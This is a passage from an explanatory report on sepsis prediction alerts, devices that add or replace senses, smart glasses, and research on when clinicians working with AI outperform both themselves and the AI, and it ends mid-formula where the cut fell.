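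An alert can also be correct but add no new information. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that this model's measured performance dropped from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The second version does better. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, depending on the health system.

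### Silencing repeat alerts

A patient whose score stays high can set off repeated alerts, so many hospitals silence the alerts for a while after the first. When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing them for eight hours, the number of alerts fell substantially, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule on the Boston data, and the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think early false alerts are the cause. Patients who develop sepsis often have a high score well before it starts. If an alert goes off at noon and sepsis begins at 7 p.m., the rule blocks every warning in the hours when one would be most useful.

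The result is a reason for caution about the rule, though the harm in real care might be smaller than in the simulation. A nurse who examined the patient at noon may watch him more closely for the rest of the day, which the simulation leaves out. A hospital could also let a sharp rise in the score end the silence early, but neither team tested that.

### Who gets the alert and what they do

An alert helps a patient only if someone acts on it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that just three of 11 studies had examined patient outcomes or care. In one, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arriving when alerts were used, compared with about 60% under standard care. The other two studied COMPOSER and TREWS, systems developed at university hospitals.

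*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction tool from the University of California San Diego. To reduce false alarms, it was designed to label a patient "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction when the data look unlike anything in its training. The university's two emergency departments sent COMPOSER's alerts to nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor.

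Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared the 705 days before the model's launch with the 145 days after it. After the launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier period had predicted 11.4%, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives. However, the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that the rate would otherwise have risen. The death rate clearly fell at only one of the two hospitals.

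The nurses' responses were associated with large differences in how soon patients received antibiotics. In more than half of cases, the nurse chose "will notify MD immediately". Boussina and colleagues estimate that an 80-year-old man with a typical medical history would receive antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose that response, and 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "no infection suspected". Part of this gap must reflect the patients themselves. A nurse is more likely to call the doctor about someone who looks very ill, and a doctor would treat that person quickly in any case.

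Boussina and colleagues describe similar evidence for TREWS, a tool from Johns Hopkins University. In a study at five hospitals, deaths, organ failure and length of stay all fell when a clinician confirmed the alert. That study wasn't randomised either, and clinicians may find it easiest to confirm an alert when the symptoms are plain. The results are consistent with alerts saving lives when staff respond promptly, but they can't separate the effect of the response from the effect of the patient's condition.

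### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alerts begin to ignore true ones too, which hospital staff call alert fatigue. Mirugwe cites a finding that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023. In San Diego, nurses closed only about 6% of the COMPOSER alerts without acknowledging them. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians at the five TREWS hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and for 73% within three hours.

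The number of alerts is one likely reason for the difference, as the average San Diego nurse received only 1.65 a month. Accuracy is another. Clinicians who evaluated TREWS alerts judged that the patient had sepsis 38% of the time, though this bedside judgment isn't directly comparable with the Epic model's 14.5%, which is based on later records. The systems also differed in who received the alerts and how much clinicians had helped to design them. At clinicians' request, TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ trouble. Mirugwe warns against attributing the contrast to any single cause. The responses being compared also differ, since acknowledging an alert is a weaker response than examining the patient.

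Response rates can matter more than sensitivity, so a hospital that lowers its threshold to miss fewer ill patients may help fewer of them. In the invented example, the tool raises 16 true alerts per 1,000 patients at the lower threshold. If staff respond to 13% of all alerts, true and false alike, about 2 of the 20 ill patients benefit. At the higher threshold, the tool raises only 12 true alerts but far fewer false ones. If staff then respond to 89% of alerts, nearly 11 patients benefit.

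Ignoring alerts can also be reasonable. A nurse with eight patients has less time for the other seven whenever she follows up a false alarm. If she has learned that 24 of 25 alerts are false, giving her better alerts will help more than training her to be more diligent.

### What the filter hides

People notice false alarms because they are annoying, but when the tool misses a case, nothing appears on the screen. A nurse who sees no alert can't tell whether the score was low, just under the threshold or missing, or whether the alert was silenced. She may take the lack of an alert as reassurance, which is one form of automation bias.

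Missing scores are common in some hospitals. Epic advises against using its scores during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began during that period, and Wong and colleagues left them out of their analysis. The threshold of 14 caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases. COMPOSER labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate", but unless the hospital displays that label, a nurse can't distinguish them from healthy patients.

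Nurses can see that a patient is confused or grey in the face, whatever the program shows, but many users of data tools have no second source of information. Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could watch a scene for a blind person and describe aloud only the objects and people that matter to her. If the program leaves out a wet floor, she can't weigh the risk of slipping and has no reason to ask about it. Similarly, if a map program drops a route before a driver sees it, she can judge only the routes that remain.

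Research can also hide misses. Both validations of the Epic model counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model gave no alert and the doctors also missed the case, the patient was recorded as not having sepsis and the model was counted as correct. The published sensitivities are therefore likely to be somewhat too high, though the records don't show by how much.

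A hospital can look for such cases by having doctors examine some patients who set off no alert, but this is slow. In the invented example, 886 of the 1,000 patients set off no alert and 4 of them are ill, so doctors would have to examine about 220 to find one ill patient the tool had missed.

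## How new data reaches the human senses

A data tool has to present the data it selects through a sense its user already has. Most tools use a screen, which is little help to people who can't see it or who need their eyes for something else. Engineers can also turn data into sounds or vibrations, including data about things people can't sense, such as infrared light or the direction of north. A sensor measures the quantity, software converts it into a pattern of sound or vibration, and the user learns what the pattern means.

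### Replacing a lost sense or adding a new one

Eagleman and Perrotta (2023), in *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, distinguish three purposes. Sensory substitution replaces a lost sense, sensory expansion widens an existing one (from visible light to infrared, for example), and sensory addition provides a sense people never had.

Paul Bach-y-Rita did the best-known early work on sensory substitution in the 1960s. Blind volunteers sat in a dental chair with 400 small Teflon tips in its back, and a camera's picture determined which tips poked their skin. Over several days they learned to tell vertical lines from diagonal ones, and some learned to recognize simple objects and even faces. They improved when they could point the camera themselves. Eventually they felt the objects as some distance away, and no longer as pokes in the back.

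Touch carries much less detail than sight or hearing, so devices that send data through the skin have to compress it heavily. Eagleman and Perrotta estimate that passing on everything the inner ear picks up would take several thousand motors. Their wristband for deaf people has four, which vibrate according to how loud the sound is in different frequency bands. In one test, wearers felt the vibrations for one of 14 everyday sounds and picked the sound from three options. Their scores rose with practice. After six months, one user reported, "I perceive the sound in my head". However, recognising a doorbell is much easier than following a conversation, and both the test and the anecdote come from people affiliated with Neosensory, which makes the wristband.

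Similar hardware can replace a sense or add one. *Subconscious vibrotactile stimulation improves mobility and balance in patients with bilateral vestibulopathy* describes a belt for people whose inner ears no longer give them a sense of balance. A sensor measures how the trunk tilts and moves, and ten vibrating elements around the waist signal this to the wearer. The feelSpace belt, developed at the University of Osnabrück, looks similar but signals which way is north. Its wearers have to learn what the new sense is useful for, while patients with the balance belt already know what to do when they lean too far.

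Some hobbyists add a sense by implanting a small magnet under the skin of a fingertip. An alternating magnetic field, such as the one around a transformer, makes the magnet vibrate, and nearby nerves detect the movement. The implant needs no software, but nothing filters the signal.

### A belt that points north

The feelSpace belt contains a compass and, in its recent version, 16 motors spaced evenly around the waist. Only the motor facing north vibrates. If the wearer faces north and then turns right, the vibration moves from her stomach to her left side. Indicating one of 16 positions conveys at most four bits of information, which is little even for someone who can act on only about 10 bits per second.

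In an early study, *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016), nine people wore a belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks. Five others did the same amount of outdoor navigation practice without one. The wearers' ratings of their spatial perception and their trust in their own navigation rose week by week. One described a sense of space "extending beyond the borders of what I see". Another realised they had been using the signal without being aware of it.

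However, their performance didn't clearly change. In the main test, people walked a winding path while memorising numbers, then tried to return to the start. Neither group improved significantly. With only 14 participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The paths were also only about 20 metres across, short enough for people to find their way back using the inner ear alone. Still, the result shows why wearers' reports can't replace a test of their performance.

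Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, ran a larger test in a virtual city of one square kilometre with 236 buildings. First, 27 people wore the belt in everyday life for six weeks. They wore it for an average of about nine hours a day, including more than two hours of active training such as running or cycling. They then explored the city in five half-hour sessions, sitting on a swivel chair in a virtual-reality headset, while the belt signalled north in the virtual city. A control group of 26 explored the same city without a belt or any training. The city had no sun or shadows that could indicate direction.

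| Task | Median result, belt group | Median result, control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointing north, with the belt off | 32.4° error | 111.3° error |
| Pointing to a building out of sight | 27.6° error | 37.4° error |
| Putting a building back: direction | 36.6° error | 44.7° error |
| Putting a building back: distance | 70 m error | 92 m error |
| Putting a building back: which way it faces | 18.4° error | 46.0° error |
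| Walking to a building | 119.5 seconds | 163.4 seconds |

The large gap in the first row is the least informative about the belt's usefulness. Nobody had told the control group where north was, so they could only guess, and random guesses are off by 90° on average. The result does show that the belt group had learned the city's orientation well enough to remember it without the belt.

Pointing to buildings is a fairer comparison because both groups had seen the buildings. The belt group was about 10° more accurate on this task, but they wore the working belt while pointing, so the gain could come from a better memory of the city, the live signal, or both. The gain was also small compared with the differences between people, and two belt wearers had the largest median errors. The statistical test treated about 5,900 pointing trials as separate observations although they came from 53 people,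 which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

Schmidt and colleagues didn't assign people to the groups at random. The two groups reported using similar navigation strategies at the start, but only one then practised for six weeks, so some of the gain may come from paying more attention to directions. Earlier virtual-city studies suggest that neither the belt nor the practice is enough alone. In one, people explored the city without the belt, and in another they wore it without training first. Neither study found a significant difference in pointing accuracy. But comparing separate studies is weak evidence. A better test would include a control group that practised navigation for six weeks without the belt and then explored the same city.

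### Testing whether a signal has joined perception

A belt wearer might consult the vibration as she would a compass, or her brain might blend it with what she sees and feels. Psychologists can tell these apart by measuring how much her estimates vary. Suppose she judges the distance to a boat many times, first by sight alone and then by a new sound signal alone. If the errors of the two cues are independent and she combines them as well as possible, the variance of her combined estimates is

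1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the variances with each cue alone.

If her estimates have a standard deviation of 3 metres by sight and 4 metres by sound, the variances are 9 and 16. The combined variance is 1 / (1/9 + 1/16) = 5.76, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4 metres. Adding sound therefore improves on sight alone, even though sound is less reliable. To get this precision, she must weight each cue by its reliability, with 64% for sight and 36% for sound. If sight suggests 20 metres and sound 25, her best estimate is 21.8 metres.

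Switching between the cues can't produce this gain. If she relied on sight half the time and on sound the other half, her variance would be the average of 9 and 16, or 12.5, which is worse than using sight alone. A variance below that of her better cue is evidence that she combines them. The gain is hard to detect when one cue is much worse. If the sound had a standard deviation of 10 metres, the best possible combination would only reduce her standard deviation from 3 metres with sight alone to about 2.9.

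Untrained people seem to switch between a new sensory signal and an existing sense instead of combining them. In *Bayesian Alternation during Tactile Augmentation* (2016), Goeke, Planera and colleagues seated blindfolded volunteers on a rotating platform while a vibration moved around their waists in step with the turn. The volunteers had to say which of two turns was larger, using the vibration, their inner-ear sense of turning, or both. In the model that best fitted the 23 people analysed, each person used one cue at a time, more often the one they believed to be reliable.

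With training, people can learn to combine a new sensory signal with vision. In *Bayes-Like Integration of a New Sensory Skill with Vision* (2018), Negen, Wen and colleagues at Durham University taught 12 adults to find a cartoon whale hidden 10 to 35 metres away in a virtual sea. They heard a click and an artificial echo, with a longer delay for a greater distance. A patch of bubbles gave a rough visual cue. After about two hours of training, the variance of their answers was about 16% lower with both cues than with the better one alone. Perfect combination would have reduced it by another 26%. When the experimenters made the bubbles more or less reliable, all 12 people adjusted how much they relied on them, without feedback on the trials that had both cues. A version with a wrist motor that vibrated more strongly for greater distances gave similar results.

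The Durham group's newest study was larger but less encouraging. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026) trained 78 adults for about an hour to judge depth from the pitch of a sound. With two familiar visual cues, 52 of the 70 people analysed were more precise than with their better cue alone. With the new sound and one familiar cue, only 31 of 63 were more precise, and the group as a whole showed no gain in precision. When the visual cue became noisier, 50 of 55 people relied more on the sound, but people can do this by switching between cues without combining them, so the precision test matters more.

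Scheller and colleagues think that some people can combine a new cue with other cues and some people can't. But 31 out of 63 people showing a gain is about what measurement error would produce if nobody combined the cues. The same people tended to show a gain in both sessions, though the consistency was weak (0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the calculation of that figure had technical problems. The shorter training may explain part of the difference from the whale study, but other experiments have found gains after fewer than 220 practice trials.

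*Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* (Nardini, Scheller and colleagues, 2024) suggests checking precision together with brain activity and people's own descriptions. The group's early interviews suggest that people at first notice the new cue and the familiar one in turn, and that the two can merge into one experience after training. People can still separate a new cue from a familiar one when they choose to, which isn't always possible with two familiar cues. Adults can learn to use a new signal within hours, but the evidence that it becomes part of ordinary perception is mixed.

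### Smart glasses and head-up displays

Smart glasses and head-up displays avoid most of this learning because they can show words and arrows the user already understands. A head-up display projects information into a driver's view of the road. Some smart glasses do the same for a walker, while others have no display, only cameras, microphones and speakers. All of them leave the surroundings visible, but anything they show competes with the surroundings for attention.

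The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market research showing that shipments of glasses without displays rose by 210% from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025. Forecasters expect shipments of see-through glasses with displays to roughly quadruple from 2026 to 2030. Research has grown too, with 103 of the 163 papers in the survey dating from 2024 or later. None of these figures measure whether the glasses help the people who wear them.

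*Applications of Augmented Reality for Prehospital Emergency Care* reviewed 14 randomised trials that compared head-mounted displays with standard practice. Performance improved significantly in eight trials, didn't differ significantly in five, and got worse in one. The trials measured how soon people started or finished a procedure, how well they did it, or how much they learned, but not what wearers failed to notice around them. The results are promising for tasks with known steps, where a display can show the next step at the right moment.

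*On the Go with AR* (Kim, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) tested how the amount of virtual material in a headset display affects people's attention. People wearing Microsoft's HoloLens 2 walked through an indoor space and searched for 12 glowing gems, some real and some virtual. In one condition, the headset added only a few virtual objects. In the other, virtual material covered about two-thirds of the walls and made up roughly half of what people saw. With the denser display, people turned their heads more and were less aware of a conspicuous Godzilla model unrelated to the search. Most of the added material was clutter, so a single arrow on an otherwise clear display might distract much less.

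Moving information from a phone to glasses may therefore solve only part of the problem. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) followed people with low vision who used a phone app that highlights things around them as they walk. Eight participants said the app divided their attention between the screen and the street, and some felt less safe because they missed hazards it didn't highlight. Six suggested putting it on glasses or another wearable display. That would free their hands and save them from looking down, but they could still focus on a highlighted kerb and miss a bicycle that the app hadn't highlighted.

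Drivers face the same trade-off. *Effects of Driving Task Demands and Information Load on AR-HUD Cognitive Efficiency* notes that a head-up display reduces the time drivers spend looking away from the road, but can overload them when traffic is heavy or the display is crowded. *Eye-Tracking-Based Evaluation of Cognitive Style and Driving Task Effects* makes a similar point about crowded displays. A speed reading and route arrow that help on an empty motorway could distract at a city junction, so a good display would show less information when driving is more demanding.

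Glasses that guide people through streets still have no common safety test, according to *From Seeing to Acting* (2026). The paper recommends reporting separate figures for missed hazards, false alarms, near misses, reaction times and distraction in different weather, light and traffic, as well as whether people reach their destination. Glasses that get every wearer to the right address could still cause some to step in front of a bicycle on the way.

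## When a person with AI can beat both the person and the AI

However a tool delivers its information, the person still has to combine it with what she already believes. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that she could do better than she would alone by always following an AI that is more accurate than she is. Complementarity is harder to achieve because she must also do better than the AI, which requires overruling it sometimes and being right when she does. Most experiments don't find complementarity, and recent theoretical work tries to explain when it can occur.

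### Counting who was right

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, describe each case with three digits, which show in order whether the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, 101 means that the person overruled the AI when it was wrong, and 010 means that the person overruled it when it was right.

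The final decision is right under the codes 001, 011, 101 and 111. The AI is right under 010, 011, 110 and 111. Two codes appear in both lists, so they cancel when we subtract the AI's score from the final one. If P(101) is the share of cases with the code 101, and so on, then

gain over the AI = P(101) + P(001) − P(010) − P(110).

The same subtraction for the person's own answers gives

gain over the person = P(011) + P(001) − P(100) − P(110).

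Complementarity means that both gains are positive.

Campagner and colleagues applied the coding to seven sets of medical decisions. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's, then made a final decision. In a study of knee MRI scans, radiologists made 1,548 decisions. They rightly overruled the AI 202 times and wrongly overruled it 238 times. In one case, the radiologist and the AI both started out wrong and the final decision was right. In 11 cases, both started out right and the final decision was wrong. The radiologists' final decisions were therefore right in 46 fewer cases than the AI alone (202 + 1 − 238 − 11 = −46). Radiologists switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 46 times and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 21 times, so they got 15 more cases right than with their own first answers (46 + 1 − 21 − 11 = 15).

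In a study of colorectal endoscopy, 21 specialists diagnosed lesions from video clips. Their final decisions beat the AI by 954 + 245 − 251 − 173 = 775 cases out of 10,580, and beat their own first answers by 359. That is complementarity, which appeared in three of the seven studies:

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Final decision | When people overruled the AI, how often they were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
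| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The spinal X-ray result looks the most impressive but is based on the least data. Its counts add up to 288 decisions, which seems inconsistent with the study's description, since seven orthopaedists reading 12 images would make only 84.

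A yes-or-no label of "complementarity" also leaves out the size of the gain and the time and effort it takes, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. The ulcerative colitis study passes the test with a gain of 1.6 percentage points over the clinicians' own answers, which may or may not be worth a second look at every case. Ferrario and colleagues also point out that nobody can calculate the gain until the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI on the patient in front of her.

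### Human correction and the dominance trap

The last column of the table shows what separates the successes from the failures. Campagner and colleagues say that human correction holds when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it, or P(101) > P(010). Algorithmic correction holds when the person's original answer is wrong in more than half of the cases where they switch to the AI's answer, or P(011) > P(100).

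If people never change an answer they share with the AI, the codes 001 and 110 never occur, and the two gains reduce to P(101) − P(010) and P(011) − P(100). Complementarity then requires only human correction and algorithmic correction. If people sometimes reject a shared answer, the two kinds of correction must also outweigh any net harm from those rejections.

When the AI is the more accurate of the two, human correction is enough by itself. The AI's lead means that P(010) + P(011) is greater than P(100) + P(101), which we can rearrange as

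P(011) − P(100) > P(101) − P(010).

If the right-hand side is positive, the left-hand side must be too. So with a strong AI, complementarity depends on whether people overrule the AI at the right times. Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies, but human correction held only in the three with complementarity.

The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four failures and slightly less accurate in all three successes. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". They suggest that people rely too heavily on a strong AI and stop catching its errors.

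The failures are better explained by people ignoring good advice than by people accepting bad advice. In the knee study, the radiologist kept her right answer in 91% of the 223 cases where she was right and the AI was wrong. But in the 284 cases where she was wrong and the AI was right, she kept her wrong answer 84% of the time. In the other three failures, clinicians kept between 59% and 66% of their wrong answers after seeing a right one from the AI, compared with 23% in the colorectal study and 19% in the spinal study. The ulcerative colitis study is an exception, since clinicians there also kept 66% of their wrong answers, but they had a weaker AI and only just beat the score they got alone.

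Correcting the AI's answers also gets harder as the AI improves, even if the person reviewing them is as good as ever at settling disagreements. Like the manager who reviews an agent's orders, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that she could wrongly change.

Seven datasets are too few to show which explanation matters most, especially since none of the studies was designed to test this. Five of the datasets involved a simulated AI. The two with the largest gains involved real AI systems, and clinicians may treat a real system's advice differently.

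Even in the studies where combining a person with AI failed, the two disagreed in useful ways. In the knee study, at least one of the radiologist and the AI was right in 95% of cases, while the better of the two scored 80%. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proposes judging teams against a ceiling, the score they would get by taking the better of the two answers in every case. Someone who only chooses between the two answers could then never show complementarity, because even perfect choices would only equal the ceiling. This seems too strict as a pass mark, since a radiologist who reached 94% would fail. The ceiling is more useful for measuring how much a team could improve by choosing better between the two answers.

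### New information minus misuse

The three-digit counts record whether people overruled the AI at the right times, but not what made it possible. In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) identify two sources. A person and an AI may have different information, or they may have different abilities to use it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse the role of information in detail. Their starting point is an equation:

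benefit of the AI = value of its new information − cost of misusing it.

An AI's net benefit to a person is the value of its information minus the loss from misusing it. The value is how much her average error would fall if she combined the AI's answer perfectly with what she already knew. The loss is how far her actual decisions fall short of that. This equation holds exactly for several common measures of error, including squared error. The value can't be negative, because a perfect user could always ignore the AI. So if an AI makes someone's decisions worse, the loss from misuse must be larger than the value.

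An AI's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. Among a million people, 1,000 are ill, and each flags 700 of them along with 9,990 healthy people. A flag from either therefore means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which is too low to justify a risky treatment.

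Now suppose the doctor and the AI make their errors independently, perhaps because she examines the patient while it compares laboratory results with old records. Then 490 of the ill people get flags from both, but only about 100 of the healthy ones do. A patient flagged by both therefore has an 83.1% chance of having the disease, which is very useful for choosing a treatment even though either flag alone is nearly useless.

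If the doctor and the AI read each X-ray in the same way, they would flag the same people. The second flag would add no information, and the chance of disease would still be 6.5%. A doctor who mistook the AI's agreement for independent confirmation would believe the chance was 83%.

Amin and colleagues measure this redundancy as information overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the AI bases its answer on ten equally useful clues and the doctor knows seven of them, the overlap is 0.7. In the rare-disease example, the overlap is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both rely on the same reading of the same X-ray.

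### Low, middle and high overlap

A doctor shows correlation neglect when she knows how accurate she and the AI each are but treats their evidence as independent, so she counts every shared clue twice. Economists have found correlation neglect in laboratory experiments and in financial decisions. Amin and colleagues worked out how it affects someone estimating a quantity, such as how many days a patient will need in hospital.

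They measure the strength of evidence as 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so that the strengths of independent clues add up. Let *b* be the strength of background knowledge, *h* the strength of what the person knows about the case, *a* the strength of the AI's evidence and λ the overlap. The average squared errors are

- 1 / (*b* + *h*) for the person alone,
- 1 / (*b* + *a*) for the AI alone,
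- 1/*S* + 2λ*a*/*S*² for the person with the AI, where *S* = *b* + *h* + *a*.

The last term is the error added by treating overlapping evidence as independent. It is zero when λ is 0, because the evidence is then independent. The table below gives the errors for an overlap of 0.7, with *b* and *h* both set to 1. The final column shows the error a person could achieve with the AI if she allowed for the overlap perfectly.

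| Strength of the AI (person = 1) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The weak AI makes the person slightly worse. Its new information improves her score by about 0.014, but counting the shared clues twice worsens it by 0.026. With an AI as strong as she is, she does better than either would alone. With the strongest AI, she does better than she would alone but worse than the AI.

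An overlap of 0.7 is in the model's middle range. In this range, an AI makes the person perform worse until its strength exceeds (*b* + *h*)(2λ − 1), which is 0.8 in this example. Between 0.8 and about 1.06, the person with the AI does better than either alone. Above that, the AI does best alone.

When the overlap is below one half, that first threshold is negative, so even a very weak AI helps. More of its evidence is new than repeated, and the gain from the new part outweighs the double counting. The pair also beats both the person and the AI over a wider range of AI strengths. At an overlap of 0.25, the AI has to be about 2.6 times as strong as the person before it does better alone than with the person.

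When overlap is above ½ + *h*/(2(*b* + *h*)), or 0.75 with the numbers used here, the person and the AI never do best by working together. The person should work alone while she is the stronger of the two, and the AI should work alone as soon as it overtakes her.

### Why automation wins in this model

Amin and colleagues find that whenever the person's clues overlap with the AI's, a strong enough AI is more accurate alone than the person using it. As the AI improves, its answer takes in more of the clues the person has. When she adds her own evidence, she counts those clues twice, which pulls the estimate back towards things the AI had already considered. The stronger the AI, the more she would gain by leaving its answer alone. If AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, full automation will eventually be more accurate than a person using AI.

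This conclusion requires that the errors follow a normal distribution, that the person knows exactly how reliable each source is, and that she never learns from experience that the sources overlap. It also requires that the AI improves by drawing more clues at random from a fixed pool, which keeps the overlap roughly constant from one generation of models to the next. The pool must be large enough for the AI to reach the threshold.

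That last assumption can fail. Suppose a nurse knows 20 clues about a patient, and the AI can never have access to more than 20, of which she knows 5, so the overlap is 0.25. Even if the AI uses all 20 of its clues, its strength only equals hers, and it would need 2.6 times her strength to do better alone. However much its developers improve it, the nurse with the AI beats the AI, because she knows 15 clues it can never access.

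New sensors can change this in either direction. If a bedside camera gave the AI the nurse's other 15 clues, its pool would grow to 35 and include all of hers. The overlap would rise to 0.57, and the AI could become 1.75 times as strong as she is, above the new threshold of about 1.3. She would then do better to leave the decision to it. If a sensor instead supplied 15 clues that nobody had before, such as subtle changes in a blood protein, the overlap would fall to 0.14. The AI could reach the same strength of 1.75, but it would need about 4.2 to beat the nurse working with it, because she would still have clues it lacked.

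Training people to spot repeated evidence could also help. They would waste less of what the AI offers, which would raise the threshold for automation. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. Such an AI might be a better assistant even if it scored no better on a standard test.

Later in 2026, the same six researchers checked their account against 2,199 answers from ChatBench (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*). In this experiment, online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone and then saw a response from one of two language models.

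The workers scored 61% alone and 82% after seeing a model's response. With GPT-4o, the stronger model, they scored 85%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88%. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, they scored 79.5% and the model alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to count as complementarity.

The workers' main problem was giving the AI too little weight, a little over a quarter of what an ideal user would. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that followed it 92% of the time, which raised accuracy to 87.7%, just below the model's own score. Double counting was a smaller problem. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and the data ruled out the possibility that workers were ignoring it completely.

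Distrust can sometimes help. In a version of the model that includes distrust, people who discount the AI also discount the evidence they would otherwise count twice. At the level of distrust Kong and colleagues measured, a weak AI would make people's decisions worse only if the overlap were above about 0.86. The best amount of trust therefore depends on the AI and the task. For Llama, the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. The rule used only the worker's confidence and Llama's usual accuracy on the question, while the workers could read the response and judge whether its reasoning made sense.

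### Why no fixed rule is safe

Having software combine the doctor's estimate with the AI's is a risky way for a hospital to try to avoid these problems, as *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows. The paper assumes that the doctor and the AI are both calibrated, so if the doctor gives each patient in a large group an 80% chance of being ill, about 80% of them are ill. A fixed rule then turns the two percentages into a yes or a no, for instance by averaging them or by following whoever is more confident.

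Peng and colleagues prove that any such rule will, on some set of cases, be less accurate than both the doctor and the AI, unless it essentially always follows the same one of them. Here is a small example, built in the same way as their proof, with 22 patients:

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | Healthy | 80% | 33% | 57% |
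| 1 | Ill | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 8 | Ill | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | Healthy | 33% | 80% | 57% |
| 1 | Ill | 33% | 100% | 67% |

Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that each of 22 patients is ill, and both are calibrated. The doctor says 80% for ten patients, of whom eight are ill, 33% for three, of whom one is ill, and 100% for the other nine, who are all ill. If each calls a patient ill when the estimate is above 50%, the doctor and the AI make three mistakes each. Averaging their estimates, or using the more confident one, labels all 22 patients ill and produces four mistakes.

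The proof does this for any rule that sometimes disagrees with the doctor and sometimes with the AI. In the top half of the table, the rule does worse than the AI and no better than the doctor. In the bottom half, it does worse than the doctor and no better than the AI. When the two halves are combined, the rule does worse than both.

Calibration doesn't prevent this because it describes each estimate separately. The doctor's 80% estimates are correct on average, but not in the cases where the AI's estimate is 33%. If the hospital had kept records of both estimates, it would have seen that patients with this combination were always healthy. A rule learned from those records would make no mistakes. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful combinations need either data of this kind or a guarantee that the errors are independent, which nobody can usually give for a person and an AI.

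The one safe exception is a calibrated estimate of exactly 0% or 100%. Such an estimate is always right, so no other information can undermine it. The doctor could make every decision except those where the AI is certain, which would correct one of her three mistakes in the example. High confidence isn't enough, and certainty is rarely justified in real systems. Still, the exception supports giving one side the decision and asking the other to catch only obvious errors.

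The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that combining estimates usually fails. It also covers only yes-or-no decisions where every mistake counts equally. When accuracy is measured by squared error, averaging the two percentages never does worse than the less accurate source. A doctor who can examine the patient also has more information than the two percentages, which is how the endoscopists could beat both their own first answers and the AI.

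### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Records of past cases are often missing for a new model or a new kind of question. A scientist can collect thousands of AI forecasts about possible experiments and see how they differ from her own, but running the experiments to learn who was right would take years. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when using such forecasts guarantees that she will do better than she would without them.

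If her errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, she only has to assume that the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum connection with the truth. If the errors tend to go the same way, the guarantee requires

*c* < *d* × *n*.

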